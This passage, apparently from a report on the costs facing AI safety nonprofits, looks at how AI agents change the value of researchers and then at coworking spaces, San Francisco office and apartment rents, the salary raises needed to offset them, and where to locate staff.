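Agents may make the best researchers more valuable even as they reduce the need for others. For more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers, the daily peak number of agents running at once averaged at least four. A researcher who picks a poor question can now waste four agents' work as well as their own.

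Suppose one researcher chooses projects that are 20% more valuable than a colleague's. If each completes one project a month, the first produces extra value equal to 0.2 of the colleague's projects. If agents let each complete three, the gap grows to 0.6, and an employer could justify paying a premium three times as large for the better judgement. Epoch AI explains star researchers' pay in much the same way.

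AI agents could reduce demand for junior staff, because they increasingly run routine experiments and fix code, which are common first jobs in research. A nonprofit might then hire fewer beginners and offer higher salaries to people who can direct a project. That would relieve the staff shortage for a few years but worsen it later, because junior staff are the main source of future research leads. Funders could avoid this by paying for junior posts as training, even where an agent would do the immediate work more cheaply.

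The premium for human judgement may not last either. The people OpenAI interviewed criticised its agents' research judgement, and they credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. If agents catch up, senior researchers will become less scarce, and a safety group's output will depend much more on how much compute it can afford.

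## Office space and housing costs

Safety groups pay for their offices directly and for their employees' housing indirectly, through salaries. In San Francisco, housing has become the bigger problem. The past year's rise in office rents adds about $1,200 to the annual cost of each employee, while fully offsetting the rise in apartment rents would take roughly $16,000 to $22,000 in extra pay.

### Workplaces built for safety researchers

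Many safety groups work in Berkeley, across the bay from Anthropic and OpenAI, or in London, home to Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. Both cities have coworking spaces mainly for people who work on AI safety.

Constellation, in downtown Berkeley, hosts more than 250 people a week, according to LegalTech Roles' *Constellation Brands*, a job-board entry that mistakenly lists it under a drinks company's name. One version of Constellation's *Site Operations Lead* advert mentions five floors of an office building, while another mentions four. Open Philanthropy's *Constellation* page records a $3 million grant in June 2023 for the office, then used by people from roughly 20 organisations.

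FAR.AI runs a smaller space nearby, FAR Labs, which opened in March 2023. It grew to about 30 members and was aiming for 40 to 50. Its fees covered all or nearly all of its costs.

Lighthaven, also in Berkeley, is a campus of about 30,000 square feet that hosts conferences, researchers and training programmes. Its owner, Lightcone Infrastructure, spent about $3.6 million on it in 2025, including $1 million of mortgage interest, and earned $3.2 million from clients. The spending comes to about $120 per square foot, well above the price of ordinary offices in San Francisco, but it includes the cost of running events. Lightcone still depended on donors for its other projects, and expected to start selling the campus if it raised less than $1.4 million for 2026.

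The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) opened in September 2023. Its early residents included Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and several training programmes. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* page records £640,000 over two years for the coworking space. Open Philanthropy then gave £563,600 in general support, and added another £1,268,000 in March 2025.

### Ordinary desks and community desks

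A group that only needs a workspace has many options. LiquidSpace's *Workstation West Berkeley* listing offers a dedicated desk for $425 a month and a three-person office for $1,500. In an undated price list, LISA charges £648 a month (about $870) for a dedicated space and £450 for a first-come, first-served hot desk. Weekday lunches and dinners cost another £340.

LISA's prices probably don't cover its costs. They include value added tax, so at the standard 20% rate LISA keeps £540 of the £648. The March 2025 grant equals the fees from nearly 200 dedicated desks for a year, or 100 for two years. Some of the grant will have paid for other things, but LISA's funder probably still pays for part of a charity's office there. If that funding stopped, the charity's rent could jump without any change in the London property market.

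Space in a shared AI safety office is also harder to supply than ordinary office space. A landlord can let an empty floor within weeks, but a shared safety office needs staff to run it and enough good researchers to attract others. Admitting anyone who can pay would fill the office faster but make it less useful, so Constellation offers places through fellowships, an incubator for new organisations and hosted visits.

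A price index doesn't capture scarcity under this kind of rationing. If a surge in grants doubled the number of people who wanted a desk at Constellation, the result would probably be more rejections rather than higher rent. Funders can pay for another floor, but that wouldn't quickly create another community.

Mox, a coworking space in San Francisco, lets staff from partner organisations such as Redwood and FAR.AI work there for free twice a month. That may be enough for a group that already has an office but wants to meet people.

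### San Francisco's office market

About a quarter of San Francisco's office space is empty, yet rents are rising. Kidder Mathews' *San Francisco Office Market Report* (2026) put vacancy at 26.0% in the third quarter, down from 31.1% a year earlier. The average asking rent, which includes most of the building's operating costs, rose 8.7% to $74.79 per square foot a year.

*San Francisco's AI Rebound Is Real, and So Is the Concentration Risk* (Kaufman, 2026) cites two other estimates of vacancy from property-data firms, one below 20% and the other 26.8%, slightly higher than a year before. The firms count different buildings. Kaufman, who runs a property company, argues that both could be right because AI companies have filled the best buildings in a few blocks while older offices elsewhere stand empty.

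Rents fit that explanation. The table uses second-quarter figures from CBRE's *San Francisco Office Figures Q2 2026* (2026) and assumes 200 square feet per person, including meeting rooms and corridors.

| Space | Rent per square foot | Change in a year | Yearly rent per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission Bay/China Basin, where OpenAI has expanded | $111.93 | +26.5% | $22,400 |
| Class A (the best buildings) | $80.28 | +5.6% | $16,100 |
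| City average | $72.96 | +6.2% | $14,600 |
| Class B (older or plainer buildings) | $54.53 | +3.4% | $10,900 |
| Civic Center/Van Ness | $43.17 | −13.7% | $8,600 |

A charity that doesn't need to be near OpenAI can avoid most of the increase. Even the citywide average rent was 17.5% below its early 2020 peak. Nearly 60% of the new leases that Kidder Mathews counted in 2026 were for less than 5,000 square feet, enough for about 25 people, so small groups aren't at an obvious disadvantage. Tenants may also pay less than the asking rent. In *Tenants in San Francisco Seeking Record Office Space* (2025), Bayle Smith of the property research firm Green Street expected landlords to keep offering generous concessions, such as rent-free months.

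Property researchers attribute much of the recovery to AI companies. The Real Deal's *AI boom fuels San Francisco's latest office leasing achievement* (2025) reports that these companies leased 2.5 million square feet in 2025, about 23% of CBRE's total for the year. CBRE's *San Francisco Office Figures Q1 2026* (2026) puts their share at 58% in the first quarter of 2026 and attributes double-digit rent increases in two districts to them. But these leasing shares don't show how much of the rise in rents AI companies caused. AI companies held only about 12% of the city's occupied space at the end of 2025, and the city government signed the largest lease in the second quarter of 2026.

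No evidence links AI safety budgets to rents in San Francisco, Berkeley or London. In San Francisco, a large effect is implausible because safety nonprofits would need little space compared with the total leased. If they hired 1,000 more people there in one year, they would need about 200,000 square feet. Anthropic took more than that in one lease in the second quarter, and all tenants together leased ten million square feet in the first nine months of the year.

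Office rent also has little effect on a safety group's total costs. If premises are 10% of the budget, as in the earlier invented examples, an 8.7% rise in rent adds 0.9% to costs. Even Mission Bay's 26.5% rise would add 2.7%. Premises may be a much smaller share for a group that pays as well as METR, because an average San Francisco office costs about $15,000 per person, compared with a pay package of $419,000.

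These percentages don't apply to Berkeley or London, which are separate markets. But office costs would matter as much as salaries only if offices took up far more of the budget or rents rose far faster.

### From apartment rents to salaries

Wang (2026) reports in *加州4城市躋身全美十大租金最高城市* that a one-bedroom apartment in San Francisco rented for $4,410 a month at the start of December, 26% more than a year earlier. The same apartment would have cost $3,500 in December 2025, so a tenant needs another $910 a month, or $10,920 a year.

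An employer has to pay more than $10,920 to cover this, because the employee owes tax on the raise. If tax takes a fraction t of each extra dollar,

extra gross pay = yearly rise in rent / (1 − t)

The tax rates below are rough assumptions that cover federal, state and payroll taxes.

| Current salary | Tax on extra pay | Raise needed | Raise as share of salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 30% | $15,600 | 16% |
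| $150,000 | 40% | $18,200 | 12% |
| $250,000 | 45% | $19,900 | 8% |
| $394,000 | 50% | $21,800 | 6% |

All of the raise goes to rent and taxes, so the employee is no better off, and the employer gets no additional research. For a charity that spends 70% of its budget on staff with salaries of $250,000, the raise would add about 5.6% to total costs, six times the effect of the rise in office rents.

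Most employers won't have to pay the full amount. Rent figures like Wang's usually cover apartments on the market, and San Francisco limits yearly increases for existing tenants in many older buildings. If only three of a charity's ten employees have moved in the past year, raising everyone's pay by $18,200 costs $182,000, though those three need only $54,600 in total. New recruits moving to the city face the whole increase, so starting salaries should rise first.

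Higher rents in San Francisco make jobs in cheaper cities more attractive, but they don't alone make a local lab's job better than a nonprofit's, because staff at both face the same rents. A San Francisco nonprofit may therefore lose people to other cities rather than to local labs, unless the rent increase makes a lab's higher pay harder to turn down.

No plausible raise at a nonprofit would make up for the rise in San Francisco house prices for senior staff who want to buy a home. The median single-family house there cost $2.39 million in October, up 29% in a year, according to figures Kaufman cites. The increase of about $540,000 is more than a year's gross pay at the middle of METR's range. Kaufman also reports that employees are borrowing against private company shares to make cash offers.

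AI companies' hiring probably explains much of the increase in rents. Gilman (2026), in *Lurie declares ‘rent emergency’ as S.F. rents spike due to AI boom*, blames the boom for a 26% rise in median rents, which led the mayor to announce measures in September to help tenants. Berger (2026), in *San Francisco Apartment Vacancy Falls to 20-Year Low*, also points to a lack of new construction, which makes the supply of homes less responsive to rising rents.

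The labs can therefore raise a nonprofit's salaries both by bidding for its researchers and by hiring people who compete with them for apartments, which drives up rents. A surge in safety grants would raise rents only slightly more, since safety groups employ so few of the city's tenants. If the AI companies stopped growing, rents would probably fall or at least stop rising. Kaufman notes that earlier pauses in the technology industry left San Francisco with a lot of unwanted office space to sublet.

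Short-term trainees have the least protection from rising rents. The *Astra Fellowship*, a five-month programme at Constellation, pays a stipend of $8,400 a month. Rent on a one-bedroom flat in San Francisco would take 53% of that before tax. Fellows can share a flat or live somewhere cheaper in the East Bay, but if stipends don't keep up with rents, the programme will increasingly favour people with savings. Astra also gives each fellow about $15,000 a month for compute and other research costs, so raising the monthly stipend by $910 would increase its spending per fellow by less than 4%.

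### Choosing a location

The case for an expensive city is that researchers do better work near others in their field. They can get criticism of an idea over lunch instead of waiting for a scheduled call, and managers can hire people whose work they have already seen. LISA says its members value shared meals for the useful conversations, and researchers from Google DeepMind have given talks there. Constellation says dozens of participants in its programmes have gone on to safety-focused jobs at METR, Redwood, government institutes and the labs.

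This is weak evidence that the offices caused those successes, because it comes from the organisations that run them, and Constellation selects promising people who might have found similar jobs anyway. Constellation's list of destinations also includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Being close to the labs helps a nonprofit learn what they are doing, but it also makes it easier for staff to leave, because they could change employers without moving house.

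Funders could measure the benefit by choosing at random among applicants who narrowly qualify for a visiting place, then comparing the later research and jobs of those who got a place with those who didn't. Until then, a nonprofit can work out how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost.

Suppose hypothetically that a cheaper city saves $2,000 a month on an apartment and $10,000 a year on office space per person, and that staff accept lower pay that leaves them equally well off after tax and rent. At the tax rates above, a researcher on METR's package would cost $58,000 less a year, and an operations employee on $150,000 would cost $50,000 less.

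| | Researcher | Operations employee |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and office in San Francisco | $434,000 | $165,000 |
| Pay and office in the cheaper city | $376,000 | $115,000 |
| Extra output needed to justify San Francisco | 15% | 43% |

A 15% gain seems plausible for a researcher who depends on frequent discussion with colleagues or lab staff, but a 43% gain from having a bookkeeper in the same city does not. A nonprofit could therefore keep its research team together in Berkeley or London and let many of its finance and administration staff work elsewhere. Those who run the office or look after visitors would still have to be there.

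The savings would be smaller for researchers whom a San Francisco lab is trying to hire, because they may refuse a pay cut wherever they live. For this group, a stronger reason to allow remote work is the larger pool of candidates. Some good researchers can't move because of a partner's job, children or a visa, and no salary a nonprofit could offer would change that. For an employer as short of candidates as METR, one more qualified person is worth far more than the saving on office space.

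Someone who studies an open-weight model on rented chips can work from almost anywhere, while evaluators who handle a lab's confidential information may need a secure office. New researchers usually need more supervision than experienced ones, and a supervisor in another time zone will find it harder to notice when they are stuck.

Long visits are a compromise that costs less than moving everyone permanently. Constellation's visiting fellowship brings full-time safety researchers to Berkeley for three to six months. Six months in a one-bedroom apartment costs about $26,000 at San Francisco prices, less than half the $58,000 a year that a permanent move would cost the employer. A researcher who already has a strong network might need only a few weeks.
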